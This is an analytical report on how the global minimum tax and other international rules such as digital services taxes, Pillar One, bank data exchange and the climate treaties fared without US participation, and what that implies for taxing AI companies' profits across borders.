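Corporate tax rates show no sign of a new race to the bottom. The average rate in OECD countries fell from 24.7 percent in 2015 to 23.3 percent in 2021, then rose to 24.2 percent in 2025. In the 22 jurisdictions that Koch and colleagues classify as tax havens, the average rose from 13.3 percent in 2021 to 14.6 percent in 2025. The minimum tax may have helped raise rates, but governments also needed money after the pandemic. The figures also end before the exemption and the allowance took effect.

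The allowance matters particularly for American groups because it also applies to domestic top-up taxes, the only top-up taxes they still face. A low-tax country that wants to keep an American factory can now cut the factory's tax bill within the rules, without risking the recognition of its top-up tax or giving up the revenue that tax raises from other companies.

### How the predictions look at the end of 2026

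The evidence so far best supports the view that the agreement survived. Low-tax countries have kept their taxes, a few more countries have joined, and the United States is still the only one with the full exemption. The International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two* noted in September that Trump had dropped the threat of retaliation, and quoted Milin's view that the package "simultaneously waters down and preserves" the tax. That seems fair. But less than a year has passed, and it is easy to keep a new tax for a few months when the revenue is just starting to arrive.

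Exemptions have not spread, although Brazil's approach and the complaints from China, Poland and the Czech Republic show that other countries want them. The Inclusive Framework will take up further requests in 2027 and 2028, so this prediction has hardly been tested. Little will change if Brazil alone wins recognition, but if China and India follow, or if members loosen the criteria to let them in, the American exemption will appear to have opened the way for others.

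The prediction that the minimum tax will unravel has the least support. By Cui's reasoning, governments such as Germany's should lose interest in the parent-country rule once low-tax countries collect the money first. Low-tax countries now collect much of it, yet Germany and the Netherlands are amending their laws and show no sign of repealing them. However, the number of parent-country rules has almost stopped growing, with only one more in 2026. Cui's theory would look much stronger if a large home country dropped the rule, and stronger still if Ireland, Singapore or Switzerland repealed its domestic tax or found a way to refund it to American groups.

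The first sign of profits moving will probably come from American companies' accounts for 2026, which they will start to publish in early 2027. A sudden rise in the tax they save through the Cayman Islands would suggest that the exemption has let them shift profits there again. The official American data for 2026 will appear around the middle of 2029 if they keep to the same schedule, and the Inclusive Framework may have finished its review by then. Returns for the domestic top-up taxes should arrive about a year earlier, but they will show only what American groups paid in countries that charge the tax.

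## How other international rules have fared without the United States

The minimum tax has so far survived the American withdrawal, but it is only one case. The United States has also opposed or stayed out of rules on digital taxes, bank accounts and greenhouse gases. How much of each rule lasted depended partly on whose consent it needed and what the United States threatened.

### Digital services taxes

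A digital services tax is a national tax on the revenue that large digital firms earn from users in a country. A government can introduce one without other countries' agreement. Nineteen countries have one and another 21 have proposed one, according to EconoFact's *The US – EU Dispute Over Digital Services Taxes*. Euronews' *Taxing tech* (2026) reports that European rates are mostly 3 to 5 percent, though Hungary charges 7.5 percent.

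Because the tax applies to revenue, a firm cannot avoid it by booking its profit in Bermuda. The tax can also take a share of profit much larger than its rate. At the French rate of 3 percent, a firm with €1 billion of French revenue owes €30 million, which is 10 percent of its profit if its margin is 30 percent and 60 percent if its margin is 5 percent. American firms cannot credit the tax against their US income tax.

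The French tax applies to Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, but to hardly any French companies except the advertising firm Criteo. American officials call this discrimination. Avi-Yonah, Kim and Sam (2022) reply in *A New Framework for Digital Taxation* that American firms pay most of the tax because they dominate the market, and that Alibaba or Tencent would owe it too if they became global providers. They are right about how the taxes are written, but a tax that falls almost entirely on one country's firms gives its government a strong reason to retaliate, however the law defines discrimination.

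The United States first tried tariffs against countries with digital taxes. In June 2021 it announced them for several, including Austria and India, and suspended them the same day. That October it reached a truce with Austria, Britain, France, Italy and Spain, according to the timeline in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Section 301 Investigation Digital Services Taxes*. The five could keep their taxes until Pillar One, the other half of the 2021 deal, replaced them. Turkey later accepted the same terms. The truce has since lapsed, according to Tax Foundation's *Digital Services Taxes Europe* (2026), and Pillar One has not taken effect.

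Avi-Yonah and colleagues concluded in 2022 that American trade sanctions had not pressured France to drop its tax. Their conclusion is weak evidence about what tariffs can achieve, because the United States had suspended the sanctions while negotiations continued.

### Why Canada gave way and Europe did not

On 27 June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital tax, three days before the first payments were due. Canada then halted collection and announced it would repeal the tax to help the talks, according to EY's *G7 statement on Global Minimum Tax (Pillar Two); Canada rescinds tax*.

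The European countries in the truce kept their digital services taxes. Britain, France, Italy, Spain and Austria collected about $3.6 billion from them in 2025 and $13.1 billion since 2020, according to CCIA's *2026 Status of Key Digital Services Taxes* (2026). CCIA is a lobby group for technology companies that opposes the taxes, so it has an interest in making them look expensive.

Canada was much more exposed, since about three quarters of its goods exports go to the United States. It also had less to lose by giving way, because it had not yet started collecting its tax regularly, while European governments had been collecting theirs for years.

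It is harder to explain why European governments kept their digital taxes, because several of them gave up the backstop rule for American companies that same month, and the proposed Section 899 would have punished countries for both. One likely reason is that the digital taxes had already raised money from American groups, while the backstop rule had not. The US government also agreed to drop Section 899 in return for the minimum tax exemption alone, so European governments could give up the less valuable tax and keep the other.

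### The 100 percent tariff threat

On 26 June 2026 Trump threatened an immediate 100 percent tariff on all goods from any country that imposed a digital tax on American companies. CBS News reported in *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax* that he complained some European countries were close to introducing such a tax and said the tariff would override existing trade deals. The EU had ratified its own trade deal with the United States a day before the threat. Stan (2026) reported in *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes* that the EU did not give way.

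The earlier illustration implies that a country that collects $1 billion from a digital tax and would lose $50 billion to a 100 percent tariff should drop the tax if the chance of the tariff is above 2 percent. A government that keeps the tax despite such a threat must think either that the tariff is very unlikely or that giving in would invite further demands.

Governments had good legal reasons to doubt the threat. Earlier in 2026 the Supreme Court had ruled that Trump's tariffs under an emergency powers law were unlawful. *The Shipment*, a trade commentary from the Washington think tank American Action Forum, points out that the president had no authority to impose the new tariff until the administration completed a formal trade investigation. It could do so, for example, under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which covers unfair foreign practices.

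The wording of the threat left it unclear whether existing taxes were covered. Trump was reacting to plans for new ones, and Euronews lists Belgium, Czechia, Latvia, Norway, Slovakia and Slovenia among the countries that had announced or signalled such plans. Deterring a government from introducing a tax is often easier than making it give up money it already receives, so the threat could succeed even if France and Britain kept their existing taxes unchanged.

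By August 2026 the United States had imposed new tariffs, but not over digital taxes. According to the law firm Covington's *Current and Forthcoming Section 301 Trade Actions by the Trump Administration* (2026), goods from 60 economies faced tariffs of 10 to 12.5 percent from 24 July because those economies did not properly ban imports made with forced labour. Covington lists digital taxes only as a possible subject for a later case. *Digital services taxes target of draft Section 301 actions, USTR says* (Hubacker, 2026) reports that the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said in April that some cases over digital barriers were already in draft.

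The forced-labour case should worry countries that rely on the legal process for protection. The administration reached its finding 82 days after opening the investigation. It also acted against 60 economies at once, although the earlier illustration suggested that retaliating against many countries together would be too costly. The comparison is not exact, because officials meant these tariffs largely to replace the ones the court had struck down, and a tariff also raises revenue. But the case weakens the assumption that a large group of countries can deter American retaliation.

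### Pillar One and the American veto

Pillar One would have let market countries, meaning those where a group has its customers, tax part of the group's profit even if it had no office or factory there. It covered groups with revenue above €20 billion and a profit margin above 10 percent, with a possible cut in the revenue threshold to €10 billion after seven years. Tax Foundation's *Global Tax Agreement* gives the main formula, and countries would have divided the result in proportion to sales:

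> profit shared among market countries = 25% × (group profit − 10% of group revenue)
>
> one country's share = shared profit × (sales in that country ÷ worldwide sales)

For example, a group with revenue of €100 billion and profit of €30 billion has €20 billion of profit above 10 percent of revenue. Market countries share a quarter of that, or €5 billion. A country with 4 percent of the group's sales can tax €200 million, which yields €50 million at a 25 percent corporate tax rate.

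A 3 percent digital services tax on the same €4 billion of sales would raise €120 million. Pillar One would raise as much from this group only if the group's profit margin reached 58 percent. The comparison favors digital taxes, because they cover only some kinds of revenue, while Pillar One covered most industries. A country might therefore have gained from drug and consumer goods companies what it lost from search engines. But the example shows why a government with a working digital tax might hesitate to join the treaty. Countries that joined had to give up digital taxes on all companies, including those too small for Pillar One, according to the OECD's *Multilateral Convention Amount A Pillar One Overview*.

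The treaty also needed American consent. To take effect, it had to be ratified by at least 30 states that were home to at least 60 percent of the parent companies first expected to be covered. The treaty measures the second condition in points, and the ratifying states need 600 out of 1,000. The United States has 486, as OECD Pillars' *OECD Releases Pillar One Amount A Multilateral Convention* explains, so all the other countries together would have only 514. American ratification would normally require a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

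The high threshold made some sense. Most of the profit that market countries wanted to tax belonged to American groups, and a treaty that the United States had not joined could not have required it to give up any of its own tax on that profit. The groups could then have paid tax twice on the same profit.

There were other obstacles besides the United States. A few other countries recorded objections in footnotes to the published text. *Taxing the Digitalized Economy* (2026), by the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal, attributes the impasse to the complexity of the rules and conflicting priorities among the members. The American veto was therefore never tested on a text that everyone else had accepted.

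The two halves of the 2021 deal are useful to compare because the same countries agreed to both on the same day. Each country could enact the minimum tax on its own, and dozens did. The other half, Pillar One, needed a treaty and has not taken effect anywhere. Avi-Yonah and colleagues suggested in 2022 that governments separate the two because only Pillar One required a treaty.

Talks on taxing the digital economy have restarted, years after governments announced a solution. In May 2026 the G7, including the United States, asked for a progress report by the end of the year, according to Bloomberg Tax's *G7 Expects OECD Progress Report on Digital Tax Talks by Year-End* (2026). Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy* reports that members of the Inclusive Framework have also told the OECD to draw up a plan for further work.

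### Bank account information

Under FATCA, a law Congress passed in 2010, a foreign bank that fails to report its American customers can lose 30 percent of certain payments it receives from the United States. Other governments saw that the same kind of reporting could help them find their own tax evaders, and in 2014 the OECD published a common standard for it. The United States stayed out of the system that followed.

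Under this standard, a bank in Jersey works out where each customer is resident for tax. If a customer lives in France, the bank reports the account's balance and income to the Jersey authorities, who send the information to France every year. France does the same for Jersey residents. The first exchanges took place in 2017, and more than 100 jurisdictions now take part, including Switzerland, Singapore and the Cayman Islands.

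The United States relies on FATCA instead. It receives detailed information about Americans' foreign accounts but sends back less, and usually leaves out account balances. This is the imbalance Saint-Amans admitted. A French resident who wants to hide money therefore has a better chance with an account in Miami than with one in Zurich. This gap is serious because the American financial system is so large.

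The other countries' system has lasted anyway and is still expanding. EY's *OECD releases 'Secretary-General Tax Report' ahead of G20 Finance Ministers* (2026) notes that 76 jurisdictions have also committed to exchange information on crypto-assets, with the first exchanges expected in 2027.

Part of the explanation is that each exchange is useful without the United States. France learns about its residents' accounts in Jersey whether or not it learns about those in Miami. Members also receive information in return for providing it, so a country that leaves stops receiving it. And the system takes no money from American companies, so the US government has little reason to retaliate. The minimum tax is also useful without the United States, but it did take money from American companies, and American objections began with that.

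### The Montreal and Kyoto protocols

In 1987, countries agreed to the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The United States was the largest producer of these chemicals, but it supported the treaty, and the Senate approved it by 83 votes to none. Members had to stop buying the chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and later had to stop selling the chemicals to those countries. A country that stayed out would therefore lose trade with a growing number of members.

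Avoiding penalties was only one reason to join the treaty. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 members created a fund to pay for their transition. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every UN member state has now ratified the treaty.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on greenhouse gas emissions for industrialised countries but included no trade measures against countries that stayed out. Months before the negotiations ended, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that set no limits for developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. The Clinton administration signed the protocol but never asked the Senate to approve it, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. As with the minimum tax, an administration agreed to terms that Congress had given no sign of accepting.

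Kyoto took effect without the United States because its threshold for entry into force was lower than Pillar One's. The industrialised countries that ratified it had to account for 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for 36 percent, so the others could reach 64 percent. Russia, with 17 percent, could still have blocked the treaty, but it ratified in late 2004 and Kyoto came into force the following February.

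The Kyoto Protocol weakened. Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011, and Japan and Russia refused to take on new emissions targets for the years after 2012, when the first commitment period ended. The economics paper *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* counts both Kyoto and the 2015 Paris Agreement among the climate agreements that failed to reduce emissions meaningfully.

Trade measures and American support explain at most part of the difference. Companies could replace the ozone-destroying chemicals fairly cheaply, and a few firms made most of the supply, whereas nearly every part of an economy used fossil fuels. A Kyoto Protocol with trade penalties might have kept more members, or it might have attracted fewer to begin with.

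### Trade penalties against a large holdout

The usual explanation for weak climate agreements is free-riding. Each country pays for its own emission cuts but shares the benefit with everyone, so it prefers others to do the work. *Think tanks explore global cooperation* (Xu, 2026) reports a related point that Clausing made at a Washington panel in March 2026. Clausing credited the Paris Agreement with creating a moral foundation and a forum for national goals, but said it lacked strong enforcement or incentives.

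Economists have proposed two trade remedies. A government can tax the carbon in imports, or a group of countries can form a climate club and put tariffs on non-members until they join. Bourany (2025) models how to choose a club's members, carbon tax and tariffs together when countries are free to leave. A higher carbon tax makes membership less attractive, so the penalty for staying out has to be stronger. The minimum tax's backstop rule is also a penalty for staying out.

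In *Global climate cooperation after 2024*, Clausing, Aldy and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition limited to heavy industry, with lower carbon prices for poorer countries. The coalition would offer its members market access, finance and technology.

Penalties work best when the members are much larger than the holdout. The Montreal Protocol's trade ban could put great pressure on a small country that needed refrigerators, while the members barely noticed the lost trade. The United States can answer a penalty with one of its own, as it threatened to do over the backstop rule, so a club must be large and united to discipline it. A club that offers benefits to its own members gives the United States less to retaliate against, but also puts less pressure on it to join.

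Melnick, a political scientist at New York University, disputes the standard account of free-riding, which predicts that a country will cut emissions less when others cut more. If countries instead tend to follow each other, American absence could do more harm than the loss of the American contribution alone, because American participation encourages others to act. But other governments do not always follow the United States. When it walked out of the UN tax talks, it urged others to leave too and none did, according to ICIJ's *Trump pulled the US out of global tax agreements and negotiations*.

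### What the lasting rules have in common

| Rule | Whose consent it needed | American pressure on other countries | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum tax | Each country's own legislature | Retaliatory tax proposed in Congress, alongside tariffs | Domestic top-up taxes; the other two rules for non-American groups |
| Digital services taxes | Each country's own legislature | Tariff threats since 2019 | Most European taxes, but not Canada's |
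| Pillar One | In effect, the United States | Threats over the taxes it would replace | Talks about further talks |
| Bank account exchange | Each pair of countries | None over the common standard | Nearly all of it, with a large American gap |
| Montreal Protocol | States using most of the chemicals | None; the United States supported it | All of it |
| Kyoto Protocol | Industrialised countries with 55 percent of the group's emissions | None comparable | The treaty, with fewer countries taking targets |

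The tax and banking rules that lasted are mostly those a country can apply on its own territory. Ireland can tax a subsidiary in Dublin, and France can tax revenue from French users, without American help. That alone does not make a rule last, because the Kyoto Protocol also relied on countries regulating activity on their own territory, and several stopped.

Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that cut its emissions shared the benefit with the whole world, whereas a country that collects a top-up tax keeps the money and one that exchanges bank data gets data back. The Montreal Protocol overcame a problem similar to Kyoto's by adding trade penalties and payments. Finance ministries also have a reason to defend a rule once their governments are collecting money from it.

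Exposure to American retaliation seems to decide the outcome in the harder cases. Canada had both a tax it could apply at home and revenue it could keep, and still gave way within days. Exchanging bank account information carries little risk of retaliation, because it costs American companies very little. But European countries kept their digital taxes despite substantial exposure, so a government's willingness to risk retaliation must matter too.

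Six cases are far too few to separate these explanations, and they are not independent. The minimum tax, Pillar One and the digital taxes were all part of the same bargaining, often between the same officials. The Montreal Protocol shows what American support can do, but not how a rule survives American opposition. The cost of compliance would also explain the contrast between Montreal and Kyoto fairly well. If a European country such as Belgium introduced a new digital tax despite the tariff threat, that would be a cleaner test. The country would have no existing revenue to defend, and the United States would have to decide whether to act.

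## What this means for international taxes on AI profits

If AI replaces many workers, governments will collect less tax on wages and will look for other revenue. The profits of AI companies are an obvious source, and most of the leading companies are American. Other countries that want to tax those profits face the same obstacle as the governments that adopted the minimum tax, possibly with far more money at stake.

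### Why AI could shrink tax revenue outside the United States

About three quarters of US federal revenue comes from labour, according to *The future of tax policy* (2026) by Korinek and Lockwood, economists at the University of Virginia. Korinek is also an unpaid adviser to the AI company Anthropic. Across the OECD, income tax and social contributions take an average of 34.9 percent of the cost of employing someone, according to Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI*. Corporate tax rates there average about 24 percent and apply only to what is left after a company deducts its costs.

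Suppose an employer outside the United States spends $100,000 a year on a worker, and the government collects about $35,000 of that in taxes. The employer replaces the worker with an AI service that costs $40,000 a year from an American company. The employer's profit rises by $60,000, and the government collects about $14,400 of the increase. The American company probably reports any profit it makes on the $40,000 in the United States or a low-tax country. The employer's government loses more than half its revenue from the job.

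The loss would be smaller if the worker found another job, or if AI made the whole economy grow quickly. It would probably be larger if competition forced the employer to pass the $60,000 on to customers.

AI may also concentrate profits in fewer companies. The Windfall Trust thinks each industry could end up with between two and ten dominant firms, because frontier models are expensive to train but cheap to run for each additional customer. This is a guess, but taxes on technology companies already go disproportionately to the United States. Six large American technology companies earned nearly half of their $11 trillion in revenue abroad between 2015 and 2024, but foreign governments received only 30 percent of the taxes the companies reported, according to an analysis cited in *Taxing Tech in Age of AI Could Fund Human Rights* (Saadoun, 2026).

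Economists are mainly interested in taxing AI rents, the profits above the return that investors need. If investors would fund a model for a return of $10 billion a year and it earns $30 billion, a government could take half of the extra $20 billion without deterring them. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) warns that rents are hard to identify in practice. A very high profit may compensate investors for the risk that the investment would fail, and a tax that takes a share of the successes without sharing the losses will discourage some investment.

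### Whether AI developers have profits to tax

The best-known AI developers are still losing money. OpenAI had revenue of about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating loss of about $10.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026). Its sales had nearly tripled in a year, but the company "remains far off from profitability", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

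Anthropic's prospectus for its share sale shows $16.3 billion in revenue and a net loss of $80.7 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). A loss about five times revenue probably includes large non-cash accounting charges, so it is a poor guide to how soon Anthropic will owe tax. Both companies can also deduct past losses from later profits, which will reduce the tax on their first profitable years.

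Established companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft make large profits, but AI is reducing the tax they pay. Congress's 2025 tax law lets companies deduct the full cost of much of their investment at once. Faler (2026), in *Corporate Tax Payments Plunge As AI Feasts on New Incentives*, reports that US corporate tax payments are falling while profits soar, and that spending on chips and data centres is a big reason. According to Clausing, receipts fell from $144 billion to $109 billion in the first five months of the fiscal year. Part of the fall is only a delay, because a company that deducts the cost of a data centre this year cannot deduct it again later. But the delay lasts as long as companies keep spending more each year.

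For now, a tax on AI developers' profits would raise very little. An opinion article in DT Next, an Indian newspaper, therefore defends digital services taxes as a stopgap, because a company owes them even when it makes a loss. A country that accounted for 5 percent of OpenAI's sales, or about $500 million in the third quarter, could have collected about $15 million with a 3 percent tax. It would probably have needed a new law first, since many existing digital taxes cover advertising and online marketplaces but not chatbot subscriptions.

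Waiting for profits to tax could also be a mistake. Korinek and Lockwood describe a later stage in which AI systems run companies themselves and reinvest nearly everything they earn, leaving little taxable profit and little human consumption. They suggest taxing the systems' capital directly at that point. In a simple model, the best annual rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, around 4 percent. The revenue would go mainly to the countries where the capital is, so the United States would collect most of it if most of the data centres were there.

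### Proposals that need American agreement

The Windfall Trust, a nonprofit concerned with sharing the gains from AI, proposes strengthening both halves of the 2021 deal. Under Pillar One, the half that never took effect, the countries where a large company sells would have shared the right to tax 25 percent of its profit above a 10 percent margin. The trust would raise that share to 30, 40 or 50 percent for the most profitable companies. It would also raise the minimum tax rate from 15 percent to perhaps 25 percent. Most countries have lower corporate rates than that, so the largest multinationals would pay a higher rate than local firms, as high earners do under a progressive income tax.

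Giving market countries a larger share of taxing rights would need a treaty, which the United States could block, as it could block Pillar One. Raising the minimum rate is legally easier because each country enacts the tax itself. But the Inclusive Framework agrees common rules by consensus. And as long as the American exemption lasts, a higher rate would miss many of the companies it is meant for. American corporations earn more than 40 percent of the profits of the world's 2,000 largest public companies, according to figures Clausing cites.

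A higher rate would also give low-tax countries more reason to stay out. For an American group with all its foreign profit in zero-tax countries, a domestic top-up tax of 15 percent costs only 2.4 percentage points more than the US minimum tax, but one of 25 percent would cost 12.4 points more. A tax haven that refused to charge the higher rate could therefore save American groups about five times as much as it can now, while their European competitors paid 25 percent.

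The Windfall Trust roughly estimates that a 25 percent minimum tax would raise at least $400 billion a year. That figure looks unattainable while American companies are exempt. The trust concedes that tax negotiators will be deeply sceptical and presents its plan as long-term. It hopes that an economic crisis caused by AI would make governments more willing to act, as the Second World War made them more willing to reform the international monetary system.

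### Proposals that other countries could adopt without the United States

Saadoun, who works for Human Rights Watch, argues for a tax convention being negotiated at the United Nations. Most bilateral tax treaties let a country tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a physical presence there. Facebook, for example, has about 65 million users in Bangladesh but no office there. African governments have proposed also letting countries tax companies based on where payments and market activity take place, which could cover digital subscriptions and therefore AI services.

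The United States has left the negotiations, but the other countries could still adopt the convention in 2027. It would bind only the countries that ratified it. A country that already has a tax treaty with the United States would still have to apply the old physical-presence test to American companies, unless it renegotiated or ended that treaty. The convention could therefore change how members tax each other's companies more than how they tax American ones such as OpenAI.

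Kenya's experience shows that the legal freedom to tax American companies is not enough to raise much revenue from them. Kenya has no tax treaty with the United States, so it can already tax American companies that have no office there. Its 1.5 percent digital services tax brought in $5 million in 2024. Kenya then replaced it with a levy at an effective rate of 3 percent, and the two taxes together raised $12 million in the fiscal year that ended in June, according to Human Rights Watch. The organization says governments acting alone struggle with enforcement. A convention could help with enforcement by requiring members to share information, though the most useful information about American companies is in the United States.

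The EU and Britain are also resisting the UN move. The campaign group Tax Justice Network criticises them for this in *Biggest winners of UN move to make profit shifting obsolete oppose it* (2026) and thinks they would benefit most from the change. Clausing doubts that UN efforts can win wide support without the United States.

Korinek and Lockwood prefer taxes that need no negotiation. They would shift taxation from wages to consumption while people are still the main consumers, and would include AI services that people buy for themselves. A token tax, for example, charges for the units of text a model processes or produces. Irwin, Wu and Barez also argue in *Position* (2026) for charging it at the point of sale. Korinek and Lockwood would exempt business customers, because a tax on AI used in production discourages investment and is passed on through every later sale. They oppose taxing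 chips and robots at this stage for the same reasons.

Most market countries already have a suitable tax, value-added tax (VAT). Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) notes that 37 of the 38 OECD members charge it, all except the United States. VAT applies to local and foreign sellers alike, so it is harder to describe as an attack on American companies. But customers pay most of it, and it leaves much of the AI company's economic rent untaxed.

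Korinek and Lockwood also discuss public investment funds that own shares in AI companies. A foreign government could buy shares once the companies are listed and would then receive part of their profits, wherever the companies reported them. But it would have to pay the market price, which already reflects the profits investors expect. The shares would therefore be closer to insurance than to a tax, because they pay off if AI turns out to be more profitable than investors expected, which may be when wage tax revenue is falling fastest.

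### Proposals for the United States to tax its own companies

AI companies have suggested several taxes on themselves, nearly all of which would go to the US government. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that taxes on tokens and computing power "deserve serious study", even though they would reduce its revenue. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a 3 percent tax on revenue from the use of AI models (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). An OpenAI paper quoted by Fortune (2026) mentions higher taxes on capital gains and corporate income, or "targeted measures on sustained AI-driven returns".

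These offers are vague about when they would apply. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for new tax revenue only in its most extreme scenario, in which unemployment reaches unprecedented levels. The framework is about American policy, though Anthropic hopes the G7 will discuss the same questions.

One idea in Anthropic's 2025 paper would help other countries. David Gamage, a tax law scholar, proposes treating a multinational and its subsidiaries as one company and dividing its taxable profit according to where its customers are. Anthropic lists the plan among ideas worth studying but does not endorse it. American states already divide companies' domestic profits in a similar way. California, for example, taxes a share of a company's US income equal to the share of the company's US sales made in California.

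Clausing has proposed a sales-based system for the United States in the past. She now thinks the country should first repair the taxes it has, and negotiate afterwards. Her plan would have Congress:

- raise the corporate rate from 21 percent to 27 percent for companies with income above $5 million, and to an effective 29.7 percent above $50 million;
- charge a minimum tax of about 23 or 25 percent on American companies' foreign profits, country by country;
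- adopt the backstop rule, so that the United States could collect from foreign groups that escape the minimum tax elsewhere;
- move the corporate tax closer to a tax on rents.

The last step combines an immediate deduction for investment with an end to deductions for interest. With an immediate deduction, the government in effect bears part of the cost of a data centre and takes the same part of the return. It roughly breaks even if the data centre earns only the normal return, and gains if the data centre earns a rent, which is a return above the normal level. Allowing interest deductions as well, as US law does now, can turn the tax on investment funded by borrowing into a subsidy. Clausing expects strong opposition to ending interest deductions completely and would accept a tighter limit.

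The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group, estimates that the plan would raise about $4 trillion between 2030 and 2039, more than half of it from the higher corporate rate. The estimate counts only a tighter limit on interest deductions and leaves out any effect on economic growth.

With the law in place, Clausing would use the 2029 review of the minimum tax to seek simpler rules and a higher floor, perhaps 18 or 20 percent. She would also like a new negotiation over who may tax digital and AI companies, since she thinks Pillar One is unlikely to be revived. Passing the law first avoids the mistake of 2021, when the negotiations came before the legislation. A later Congress could still repeal the law, but repealing a law that raises $4 trillion is much harder than renouncing a political statement. The plan's main weakness for other countries is that they would get their share only after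 the United States had collected the money.

### An AI company with $80 billion of profit

Suppose an American AI company has revenue of $200 billion and profit of $80 billion, about as much as a large technology company today. It makes 5 percent of its sales, or $10 billion, in a country where it reports no profit and the corporate tax rate is 25 percent.

Under the Pillar One formula, the profit above a 10 percent margin is $60 billion, and market countries may tax a quarter of that, or $15 billion. This country's 5 percent share is $750 million of profit, which yields about $188 million in tax. A domestic top-up tax yields nothing because there is no local profit to tax.

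What the backstop rule could have reached depends on where the $80 billion appears. Suppose it is divided like this:

| Where the company reports profit | Profit | Tax rate | Top-up to 15 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $50 billion | 14% | $0.5 billion |
| A zero-tax country with no top-up tax | $15 billion | 0% | $2.25 billion |
| Higher-tax countries | $15 billion | 28% | None |

The 14 percent is the average Clausing cites for large American companies. The company owes no US minimum tax on its foreign profits because they have the same mix as in the earlier example of global averaging. Ignoring the substance carve-out, countries with the backstop rule could have collected $2.75 billion, made up of $2.25 billion on profit in the zero-tax country and $0.5 billion on profit earned inside the United States. With the exemption, they collect nothing. If the zero-tax country introduced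 a domestic top-up tax, it would collect the $2.25 billion, but the other $0.5 billion would still go uncollected.

The American part depends heavily on the tax rate. At 10 percent, it would be $2.5 billion, more than the part from the zero-tax country. But much of the recent fall in American companies' tax comes from deducting investments early, and Clausing notes that the minimum tax rules allow for many such timing differences. The backstop would therefore have recovered less from a company than you would estimate from its current tax payments.

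The backstop would also have left many market countries with little or none of the money. The OECD's rules divide it according to where the group has employees and tangible assets, weighted equally, and ignore sales. A country with millions of chatbot users but no office would receive nothing. If the same country had 5 percent of the group's employees and tangible assets in the countries applying the rule, it would have received about $138 million.

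| Tax | What the country collects | Whose consent it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Market share of 25 percent (Pillar One) | $188 million | The United States, in effect |
| Market share of 50 percent (Windfall Trust's upper figure) | $375 million | The United States, in effect |
| Domestic top-up tax | Nothing | Its own legislature |
| Backstop rule before the exemption | $138 million, or nothing without local staff or assets | Its own legislature |
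| Backstop rule after the exemption | Nothing | The members that agreed the exemption |
| 3 percent digital services tax on all sales | $300 million | Its own legislature |
| Corporate tax on 5 percent of all profit | $1 billion | Its own legislature, unless a tax treaty forbids it |

The digital services tax raises more than Pillar One would have, and market countries would need a 40 percent share under Pillar One to match it. VAT could raise even more. If a quarter of the sales were to consumers, VAT at 20 percent would bring in $500 million, but not all of that would be new revenue, because many of those consumers would otherwise have spent the money on something else subject to VAT.

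Dividing all of the profit among countries by sales would raise by far the most revenue. It is also the option most likely to tax the same profit twice, because the United States would still claim most of the $80 billion. Clausing thinks such a system works best when countries adopt it together. She also says that if the United States went first, others would have strong reasons to follow, because companies could otherwise move profit from their countries to the United States without paying more American tax.

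### Whether taxes on AI profits need Washington's agreement

One reading of the exemption is that other countries cannot tax American AI profits for long if the US government objects. More than 30 countries had the backstop rule in their laws, and they still agreed not to apply it to American companies. A new tax on AI rents would fall even more heavily on American companies, giving the United States more reason to retaliate.

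The other reading is that the backstop was badly designed for this purpose and a better design would last. It charged one company in a group for the low taxes paid by another. Taxes on profit or sales in a country's own territory have lasted better, and a government that wants to tax AI could model its tax on them.

The second reading seems right about taxing AI but mostly wrong about taxing AI rents. The taxes a market country can easily collect on its own are taxes on sales. Some of the burden may fall on the company's profits, particularly if it has little competition, but Clausing cites early evidence that consumers bear a large part of digital services taxes. A sales tax also takes as much from a company that is losing money as from one with the same sales and a 40 percent margin. The domestic top-up tax does fall on profit, but its revenue goes to the low-tax country where the profit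 is reported, not to the country where the customers live. To tax the rents where the customers are, countries need information about the whole group and some way to avoid taxing the same profit twice, both of which are much easier to get with American cooperation.

Growth in AI profits could make governments less willing to give up a tax under threat of retaliation. In the earlier illustration, a government gave way once the chance of retaliation passed 25 percent. If AI tripled the revenue at stake and retaliation cost no more than before, the government would hold out until the chance passed 75 percent. A government that had also lost much of its wage tax revenue would be even more reluctant to give up the money. The United States could respond by threatening harsher retaliation, but it would also have more to lose from a trade war if its AI companies depended on foreign customers.

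### What the Democratic Congress could change

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. The most immediate effect is that House Republicans will no longer be able to revive Section 899 on their own, which makes a retaliatory tax unlikely for the next two years. The administration can still retaliate with tariffs under existing trade law. Congressional opposition to digital taxes may also outlast the Republican majority, because the companies that pay them will still be American.

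The US is very unlikely to return to the minimum tax before 2029. Returning would require a new law, which President Trump could veto, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. Democrats also failed to pass such a law when they last held both Congress and the White House.

The party's recent AI tax proposals are about domestic revenue. A House bill sponsored by Greg Casar, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee would charge large AI companies 2 percent of the value of their tokens or 3 percent of their AI revenue, whichever is more. The rates would rise with unemployment, and the money would pay for jobs in areas such as construction and child care. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a one-time 50 percent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans shares in the companies. As Osmonbekov describes them, these plans would spend or distribute the proceeds in the United States.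 *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists many more options for local, state and federal governments, including taxes on digital services and windfall profits.

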